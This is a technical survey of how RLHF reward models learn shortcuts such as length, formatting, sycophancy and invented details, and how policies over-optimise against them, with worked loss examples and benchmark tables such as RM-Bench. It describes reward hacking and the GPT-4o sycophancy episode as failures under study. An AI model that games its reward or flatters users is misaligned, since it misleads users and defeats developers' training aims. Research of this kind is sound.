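# Shortcut reliance in reward models: failure outside the training distribution and effects on the trained policy

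## Reward models, policies and the two places where the distribution shifts

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good a person would judge the answer to be. Developers fit it to human choices between answers, then train a language model, the policy, to write answers that get high scores. They use this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and tone.

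A reward model's score stands in for a judgement of how good an answer is. Good answers in the training data often share features that do not make them good. For example, they may be longer than the bad answers or agree more with the user. A reward model can fit its data well by responding to those features, but it then misjudges bad answers that have them and good answers that lack them. A policy trained on its scores may learn to produce answers that have these features but are not good.

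### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training into three steps. Developers first take a base model, which only continues text, and train it on example answers until it can respond to questions. They then collect preferences between answers and train the reward model on them. Finally, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

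*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, details a more recent recipe. Its reward model was a 72-billion-parameter language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score, trained on 82,000 pairs of answers. Most pairs came from public datasets of human ratings. In one of these datasets, annotators rate each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and the team discarded the ties. The team made other pairs by matching a good answer from a weaker model with a bad answer from a stronger one, because a bad answer from a weak model would have been too easy to spot.

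To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The difference m is the margin. A margin of 0 means a predicted preference of 50%, a margin of 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, which is −log P for the answer the annotator chose. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.05 at 3.

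The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on why the annotator chose A, so a margin that comes from A being correct lowers the loss exactly as much as an equal margin that comes from A being long.

### From a score to a policy

With the reward model fixed, the usual aim of policy training is to maximise

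average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where y is an answer that the policy writes to prompt x. The reference policy is the model from which training starts, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from that model's. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, the penalty goes into the reward of each answer: the score minus β times the log of how much likelier the answer has become. If the policy has made an answer twenty times likelier than it was under the reference policy, that log is about 3 nats, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 from its score. The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the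 score.

Four of the methods developers use to pursue high scores recur in the research on shortcuts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them and updates the policy in small steps, with a check on the size of each step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It replaces each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the change in that answer's log-probability.

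Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of answers, without any training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the resulting KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 nats for 1,000. The KL penalty is optional. Lambert describes it as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, but *Nemotron-Cascade* removed it and ran GRPO with eight answers per prompt for about 800 steps.

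### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the preference labels in the training data but is not what makes an answer better. If the users in a dataset are mostly right, the better answer will usually agree with the user, and a reward model can do well by scoring agreement. When a user asserts something false, the same model will score an answer that agrees with the error above one that corrects it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses flattery of this kind as its leading example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

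The apology case also suggests how to measure a reward model's shortcut reliance. This reliance is the size of the change in the model's score when we add an apology to an answer and change nothing else, so that quality stays fixed.

Ye and colleagues give a more formal definition. They divide the features that the model can detect in an answer into quality features, which carry the desired quality, and spurious features, and assume that the true reward depends only on the quality features. The two kinds occur together in the training data. In their test case, the quality features keep the same distribution, but the spurious features no longer accompany the chosen answers, and the reward model ranks far fewer pairs correctly. Because only the spurious features change, this test isolates the effect of the shortcut. Real test sets rarely allow this, since a new source of prompts tends to change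 the quality features as well, and a drop in accuracy then has more than one possible cause.

A shortcut of this sort may reach users. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. In an example Lambert reproduces, it applauded a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive. This explanation is plausible, but it does not rest on a measurement of that model's reward.

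### New prompts and changed answers

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that a reward model must be accurate beyond its training data, on states the agent has never visited. Otherwise it cannot encourage good behaviour or discourage bad behaviour that the agent has not yet tried. They reproduced an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores for the agent rose while the agent's score in the actual game collapsed.

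In language models, a reward model's inputs can differ from its training data in two ways. Developers may apply it to prompts or tasks that its comparisons did not cover. Even if the prompts stay the same, training the policy to score higher may lead it to write answers unlike those that annotators compared.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports problems with shifts in both prompts and answers. Training often became unstable or collapsed when the team used prompts from outside the reward model's data, so they drew the prompts for policy training from the preference dataset. They also left out mathematics, because including it in early runs had lowered results on a competition-maths benchmark by 2%. The answers still changed as the policy trained, and for this the team relied on larger reward models, which handled the policy's unfamiliar answers better. Smaller ones gave more weight to style than to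 overall quality.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the two routes mathematically. They bound the error in the policy's average reward by a product:

error ≤ C(prompts) × C(policy) × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data).

C(prompts) depends only on how the new prompts differ from the old ones, and C(policy) depends only on how far the policy has moved from the policies that generated the compared answers. Each factor equals 1 when nothing has shifted, and grows when prompts or answers that were rare in the training data become common. Tang and colleagues point out that the two factors have different causes and need different remedies.

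*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the second factor with a toy example. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that is strong only in the third answer, and the resulting scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. For two different answers sampled from the model, the reward ranks the better one higher about 92% of the time, but it scores the worst of the three answers highest. Best-of-N gives the following averages in this example.

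| Samples (N) | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The reward model is the same in every row. With four samples, it works as intended, mostly by selecting the first answer over the second. With a hundred samples, the rare third answer nearly always appears, and the reward model selects it.

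The bound can be loose. With the same numbers, a policy that gives only the third answer has a C(policy) of about 7, and the bound allows an error of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual overestimate is 0.24. The formula therefore helps distinguish the two shifts but predicts damage poorly. It also requires the reward model's error against the true reward, which preference labels do not directly measure.

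*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the reward model is the best possible fit for the policy's answers only at the start of training, typically for a single step. After that, even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers can leave it with the wrong fit. This assumes that the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, which seems safe for human preferences.

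Still, a reward does not always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a small language model over 100 steps of training, with a judge model's estimates of correctness as the reward, and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, and longer answers received no extra reward. These were short runs on questions with known answers, where keeping a reward accurate is much easier than in open-ended conversation.

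### Two meanings of "over-optimisation"

The literature uses "over-optimisation" for two different failures. Ye and colleagues use it for a reward model that has come to rely on spurious features of its training comparisons, while Gao and colleagues use it for a policy that has been optimised too far against a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the human judge, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, as acceptability does in the table above.

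"Overfitting to the preference data" is a clearer name for the failure in the reward model, and it leaves "over-optimisation" for the failure in the policy. The first name can still mislead, because overfitting normally shows up on held-out data. Held-out comparisons from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a reward model that relies on it will still score well on them.

The two failures need not occur together. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-N can do no harm with it, however many samples are drawn. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation finds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model, deteriorate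 in a similar way once the policy has moved far enough from the reference policy.

Researchers have often studied the two failures separately. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that researchers studying over-optimisation tend to take the reward model as given, without asking how far a policy can safely move given the preference data used to train that model. Work on shortcuts starts with the reward model instead, and *DynaCF* (2026), which proposes one of the remedies, warns that policy training can amplify whatever bias the reward model has.

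Shortcut reliance raises two questions. The first is why a feature that helped a reward model on its training comparisons leads to errors on new prompts and answers. The second is whether removing the reliance on that feature changes the policy trained with the reward model. Explaining the errors does not show that the policy would change. In the runs that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes, for example, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all correct or all incorrect, and on those prompts both the better and the worse reward gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

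## How a reward model learns a shortcut from preference data

The Bradley-Terry loss uses the annotator's choice but not the reasons for it, so a reward model can lower the loss by relying on any feature that helps predict that choice. Some of these features, such as length, are far easier for a network to detect than correctness.

### Why a shortcut lowers the loss

Suppose that annotators chose the longer answer in 80% of a dataset's pairs, and that a reward model can detect only which answer is longer. It adds a weight w to the longer answer's score. The margin is then w when the annotator chose the longer answer and −w when the annotator chose the shorter one. Writing P for 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), the average loss is

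loss = −0.8 × log P − 0.2 × log(1 − P).

The loss is lowest at P = 0.8, where w is ln 4, or 1.39. Without using the content of the answers, the model now ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, and its loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.500 nats.

A model that can also judge content still keeps its weight on length. Suppose it has a second signal, an estimate of which answer is more correct, which also matches the annotator's choice in 80% of pairs, and the two signals' errors are independent. The best weight for each signal is then 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.374. If the correctness estimate improves to match 95% of choices, its weight rises to 2.94, but the weight on length stays at 1.39. Length becomes useless only when the other signal predicts the choices perfectly.

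A shortcut that the model learns early also weakens the training signal for everything else. Each preference pair changes the model's parameters in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. This factor starts at 0.5. Once the model scores the longer answer in each pair 1.39 higher because of its length, the factor falls to 0.2 for pairs in which the annotator chose the longer answer and rises to 0.8 for the rest. The model can reduce its loss on the rest by learning what made the shorter answers better or by memorising those pairs individually.

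### When a cue always accompanies the cause

In the example with two signals, length and correctness sometimes favored different answers, so the data could determine a weight for each. The data can't do this if the two signals always favor the same answer. Suppose that annotators care only about completeness and choose the more complete answer 80% of the time, and that the more complete answer is also the longer one in every pair. A weight of 1.39 on completeness and none on length produces the same margins as 1.39 on length and none on completeness. Any other split that adds up to 1.39 also produces these margins, so the loss is 0.500 in every case.

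More pairs from the same source do not show the model how to divide the weight between the two features. They reduce the margin of error on the 80% estimate from about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs to less than 0.1 with a million, but this only makes the sum of the two weights more precise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general property of preference data: many reward functions explain the same comparisons, however many there are, and a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. To divide the weight correctly, the model needs pairs in which a short answer is complete and a long one is not.

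A few pairs that separate two features can have a large effect, which may be harmful. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with about 72,000 comparisons and deleted those that contained lists. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list, and labelled the list version as better. Without these additions, the reward model scored the list version higher in 51% of test pairs. When the additions made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, it did so in 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs were enough because, under the training loss, the weight on a feature depends on the pairs that differ in that feature, and here nearly all of those favoured the answer that had it.

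Changing the training data can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork ranks 49% of these pairs correctly, while a successor of the same size, trained on a new set of 40 million pairs, ranks 94% correctly. The new set was also much larger, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the kind of data.

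### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied which comparisons a reward model can predict from general patterns and which it gets right only after training on them. They used two datasets in which users judged the answers in their own conversations. The first, PRISM Alignment, supplied 57,900 pairs of answers from 21 language models, and users rated the answers from 1 to 100. This dataset is unrelated to the PRISM method that Ye and colleagues propose for reducing shortcuts. The second, Community Alignment, supplied 137,000 pairs, with every answer written by the same model.

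The team trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, starting from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five. They kept all of a user's pairs together, so that a reward model could not learn a held-out user's taste from that user's other choices. The counterfactual memorisation of a pair is then

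average P when the pair is in the training data − average P when it is held out,

where P is again the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.30 has a memorisation of 0.65, so the models got it right only because they had trained on it. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 has a memorisation of 0.05, which means that other pairs had already taught the models nearly all they needed.

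To find out what distinguishes these pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues automatically annotated each answer with 84 features. These covered length and complexity, emotion, politeness, the type of statement, compliance with the request, sycophancy and how human the answer made the model sound. They added information from the datasets, such as the user's background and the model that wrote the answer. They then used a small neural network to predict the reward models' behaviour from the differences between the chosen and rejected answers. The table gives the share of variance the network explained on pairs not used to train it.

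| Quantity predicted | PRISM Alignment | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| P when the pair is in the training data | 56% | 63% |
| P when the pair is held out | 52% | 38% |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 39% | 33% |

The first finding is that the reward models memorised easy pairs. P was high for training pairs in which the user had rated one answer far above the other, but in held-out pairs a wide gap in ratings made little difference to P unless the gap was extreme. Ideally, a reward model would recognise such clear cases without having seen them and memorise only the close ones. The training loss for PRISM Alignment included the gap in ratings, which could have produced this pattern, but the pattern also appeared with Community Alignment, whose loss did not include the gap.

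The models also memorised traces of how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM Alignment, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, and appeared to score new answers by recognising the style of a favoured model. They then had to memorise the pairs in which a model that was usually weaker had written the better answer. In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for users with no education beyond secondary school, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, so the reward models probably picked up some other trace of that wave in the prompts and choices.

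The third finding matches the worked example. On held-out pairs, the reward models tended to score longer and more complex answers above simpler ones, and compliant answers above refusals. They predicted the pairs that followed these rules and memorised the exceptions. In a separate analysis of PRISM Alignment, the most memorised pairs typically had a very short chosen answer, sometimes a single word.

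The evidence on length is weaker than the rest. Length and complexity together were among the strongest predictors for held-out pairs when the network had all the features, but on their own they explained almost none of the variance, so the result depends on how the analysis divides credit among correlated features. The team also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one (65% against 63% on PRISM Alignment, and 72% against 69% on Community Alignment). The extra passes probably increased memorisation.

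A repeat on PRISM Alignment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The larger model memorised slightly more, did little better on held-out pairs, and relied on the same groups of features. Verhoeven and colleagues do not extend the conclusion to models above 10 billion parameters.

### How much comes from the annotators

A reward model may favour a feature because annotators like it, or give it more weight than their choices justify. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by rewriting answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest similar. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.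 The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Counting choices in this way exaggerates part of the difference. In the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with more jargon in 54.4% of the pairs that differed in jargon. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would add about 0.18 to the score of an answer with jargon, so it would always score that answer above an otherwise identical one without jargon. People who choose jargon 54% of the time may therefore have the same underlying preference as a model that chooses it every time. However, this cannot explain why the average correlations have opposite signs.

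**Length.** Zhang and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Some of the extra words presumably carried useful content. But models still favoured the longer answer 60.1% of the time in controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, where the additions were mostly padding.

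Newer reward models can make the opposite error and favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: an older one built on the language model DeBERTa, three from Skywork's second series, and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). On school maths problems, each model scored a wrong answer against a correct answer of similar length, then against a wordier version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the first comparison but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

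One of those newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still has a correlation of 0.27 between score and answer length on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models. Longer answers in that test may be better, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether the model relies on length.

Annotators' taste explains most of the models' preference for lists. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues analysed, annotators chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one had a list. In the controlled pairs, models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time and people favoured it at a similar rate. Models and people disagreed in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate of the five features. Jargon and vagueness had the highest disagreement rates, at over 50%.

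Reward models can also learn to prefer formatting that is rare in their training data. In a collection of 700,000 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined, 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones contained bold text. When two answers differed only in bolding, a reward model trained on that collection scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time. As with jargon, a small weight on bold text would be enough to produce this result.

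**Sycophancy.** Flattery and agreement with false claims give different results. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering answer about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, so they added no preference for flattery beyond people's own, although they often disagreed with people about individual pairs. Language models used as judges chose it in 75–85% of cases.

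Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models agree with false claims. For each model, they selected questions on which it had given the right option the highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. A model that ignored the suggestion would favour every correct suggestion and no wrong ones. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model favoured the suggestion.

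| Reward model | User's suggestion is wrong | User's suggestion is correct | Confidence and correctness | Style of particular models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The DeBERTa model followed the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The AllenAI model followed almost all correct suggestions and most wrong ones. Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge these pairs, so it is unknown how much of this failure comes from the annotators.

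**Expressed confidence.** In another test, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. Hedging the correct answer this way lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge, although the hedge makes a wrong answer less misleading.

The "confidence and correctness" column comes from a related test, in which the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. It gives the correlation between the label the reward model scored highest and whether the model had identified the correct answer. A value of 1 would mean that the model scores high confidence highest exactly when it can identify the correct answer. The highest correlation among the five reward models was 0.35. This test also had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether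 the preference for confident answers comes from the annotators or from the reward models.

The last column shows whether a reward model favours text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable an answer was under that model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in strength for every reward model, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. This corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers.

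Annotators may indirectly teach a reward model to prefer the style of particular language models. In PRISM Alignment, the language models that users liked were largely the ones that the reward models scored highly. Users may have chosen these models' answers because they were good, and the reward models may have learned the models' style from those choices.

The language model that a reward model is built on also matters. Skywork used the same training procedure for its two 8-billion-parameter models in the table, but built one on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. Their results on wrong suggestions and expressed confidence differ considerably. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) likewise traces some of a reward model's biases to its base model's pretraining.

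### Finding shortcuts automatically

These tests can find only the shortcuts that researchers already suspect. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for unknown ones in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. A language model first reads sampled answers and their scores, and proposes features that the high-scoring answers share. Its instructions leave out the aim of finding biases, because it might otherwise list well-known ones.

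A second language model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature with as few other changes as possible. The average change in score measures how strongly the reward model favours the feature. Wang and colleagues keep features that raise the score but make the answer worse, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another language model proposes variations on the most promising features, and the search repeats.

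The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases, spread over seven of them. On new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting, ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The search also found a bias that few people would have thought to test, toward triple spaces between words. It started from a typing error in one sampled answer and moved from spelling mistakes to repeated words, extra spaces, and finally triple spaces. On questions about politics, triple spaces raised the reward model's score by an average of 0.41, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

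The search found a more serious bias, in which the reward model favoured answers with an invented quotation from an official when the question was about an event that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% predicted preference for the answer with the invented details. The judge preferred that answer in only 16% of pairs.

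The method depends on the judge assessing quality better than the reward model does, and the rewriting may change more than the intended feature. The search's description may also be too narrow, as with the quotation, which was one case of a broader preference for invented details.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) audited one reward model by generating explanations for 50 pairs of answers the model had scored, discarding explanations that failed a test with altered answers, and grouping the rest into six possible biases. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used reinforcement learning to turn a reward model's behaviour into a written scoring guide that people can inspect.

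*UNMASK* (2026) searches the comparisons themselves for shortcuts, without using a reward model. In RewardBench 2, it found that length, formatting and certain phrases predict which answer is preferred. The strongest predictor was the wording of an apologetic refusal in the safety questions, where every answer with that wording was preferred. A reward model could therefore do well on those questions by recognising the apology.

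### When a shortcut is also part of quality

A reward model may sometimes be right to favour the features in this catalogue. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a high score for an apologetic refusal may be correct there. A longer answer may be more complete, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred lists even when the content was about the same, so a reward model meant to predict people's preferences is correct to favour lists in those cases.

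The objection is strongest for features whose value depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork model favoured bold text but not lists across a broad mixture of prompts. When users asked for a how-to guide, it strongly favoured lists as well. This preference may be appropriate, since steps are easier to follow in a list. The objection does not apply to triple spaces or invented details, which do not improve answers to any of the prompts where the search found them.

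Fein and colleagues accept that length can matter and allow scores to be related to it. They require only that extra words not change the score when correctness stays the same. This is easy to check on their maths problems, because an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. Quality is much harder to hold fixed in open-ended writing, where added words usually make the text better or worse.

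Lamparth and colleagues offer a more general criterion. They fix a list of features and call one of them spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the list. Length may count as spurious if the list includes completeness. If the list contains only length, sycophancy and confidence, length counts as relevant because it is also a proxy for completeness. Removing its influence from the score would then remove some of the reward for being complete.

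## What goes wrong on unfamiliar prompts and answers

A reward model that relies on length does well for as long as the longer answer is usually the better one. The length-only model in the worked example had a weight of 1.39 on length, so it gave the longer answer in every pair an 80% chance of being the better one. In its training data this was correct. Suppose that developers now apply it to prompts that call for short answers, where the longer answer is better in only 30% of pairs. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 30%, and its average loss becomes

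−0.3 × log 0.8 − 0.7 × log 0.2 = 1.19 nats.

The loss was 0.50 on the training data, and guessing gives a loss of 0.69. A much smaller shift is enough to make the model's loss worse than that of guessing. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, the model ranks 60% of them correctly, but its loss is 0.78 because, for every pair, it still gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being better.

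A model that scores content as well as length makes fewer errors. The table gives the accuracy of three models, each with the weights it would learn from training data in which the longer answer is better 80% of the time. These figures assume that the correctness estimate is as accurate as it was in training and that its errors are still independent of length.

| What the model uses | Longer answer better in 80% of pairs | In 50% | In 30% |
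|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Length and a correctness estimate that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Length and a correctness estimate that is right 95% of the time | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In the middle row, length and correctness have equal weights, so the model does no better than chance when they disagree. In the last row, the correctness estimate has a weight of 2.94 and always outweighs length. That model still adds 1.39 to the score of every longer answer, and its loss nearly doubles, from 0.16 to 0.31, as the share falls from 80% to 30%. A test that reports only accuracy would not detect this reliance on length.

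### Shortcut failure and missing competence

In the test case that Ye and colleagues use to define shortcut failure, the quality features stay the same and only the shortcut's correlation with the chosen answers disappears. They write the result as

P_new(chosen answer scores higher) ≪ P_train(chosen answer scores higher),

where ≪ means "much less than". In this test, the length-only model falls to 50%. It falls below 50% only if the correlation reverses, as in the example with 30%.

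A reward model can also fail because it lacks the knowledge to judge the task. If it has learned only from everyday conversation, it may be unable to tell a working program from a broken one. Its accuracy on pairs of programs would then be close to 50% even if their styles were equally attractive. More knowledge would fix this, but a model that relies on a shortcut may already have the knowledge and give it too little weight.

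To distinguish missing competence from reliance on a shortcut, researchers can write one correct and one incorrect answer in several styles each, then have the reward model compare every correct version with every incorrect one. Low accuracy when the styles match suggests missing competence. If accuracy is high when the styles match but falls when the incorrect answer has the more attractive style, the model is relying on style. Accuracy well below 50% also suggests a shortcut, because missing competence alone would produce accuracy near 50%.

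### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on nearly 40 reward models in *RM-Bench*. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then insert an error into it, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem, checked them using known solutions and unit tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. For safety questions, the correct response refuses a harmful request or helps with one that only sounds harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

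Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Matching every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per question. In the three "normal" pairs, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" pairs, the incorrect answer does. A model that judged only content would score the same on all three types, while one that judged only style and preferred the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs.

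In one of their examples, a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score to 4.66.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy of the models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested. These are its results by type of question.

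| Questions | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Maths | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Average | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

Average accuracy on hard pairs is slightly below chance, but it differs greatly by type of question. Style barely affects the model on safety, while accuracy on the other three types averages 31%. The chat results are the clearest case of a shortcut. The model identifies the factual error in 80% of pairs when the styles match, so it often has the knowledge it needs, but it chooses the wrong answer in two thirds of the hard pairs. On code, the model does little better than guessing when the styles match, and its accuracy ranges from 31% to 76% depending on style.

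How strongly a reward model responds to style depends on its training data. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu series, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different source. The model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena scored 87.0% on easy pairs, 54.2% on normal ones and 15.5% on hard ones, close to what a model that uses only style would score. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, scored 69.2%, 61.4% and 49.7%.

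High accuracy on hard pairs can also come from the opposite shortcut. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard pairs, 67.6% on normal ones and 57.5% on easy ones, so it tends to favour the plainer answer. Ranking reward models by the hard pairs alone would give an advantage to models with this bias.

RM-Bench's style variants also differ in more than style. The concise chat answers are summaries of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while the detailed incorrect ones average about 400. Some readers might find a long answer with one mistake more useful than a single correct sentence. Putting correctness first is reasonable for factual questions, but the annotators who labelled the training data may not always have done so. The benchmark's three levels also cover only length and Markdown, so they do not measure other biases, such as the strong preference for code without any explanation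 that Liu, Yao and colleagues mention in a Tulu reward model.

### Newer reward models

Average scores on RM-Bench have risen a good deal. The table comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the second series of Skywork models. The table also shows results on RewardBench, an older test of chat, safety and reasoning in which the better answer typically comes from a stronger language model. The last three models write out their reasoning before judging.

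| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, average of all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first series, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% | 64.7% |
| Skywork, first series, Gemma 2 27B | 94.3% | 67.6% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| J1, Llama 8B | 85.7% | 73.4% |
| J1, Llama 70B | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 90.9% | 83.9% |

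The Llama 3.1 8B model in the first row is a later version of the one Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, and its average is about five points lower.

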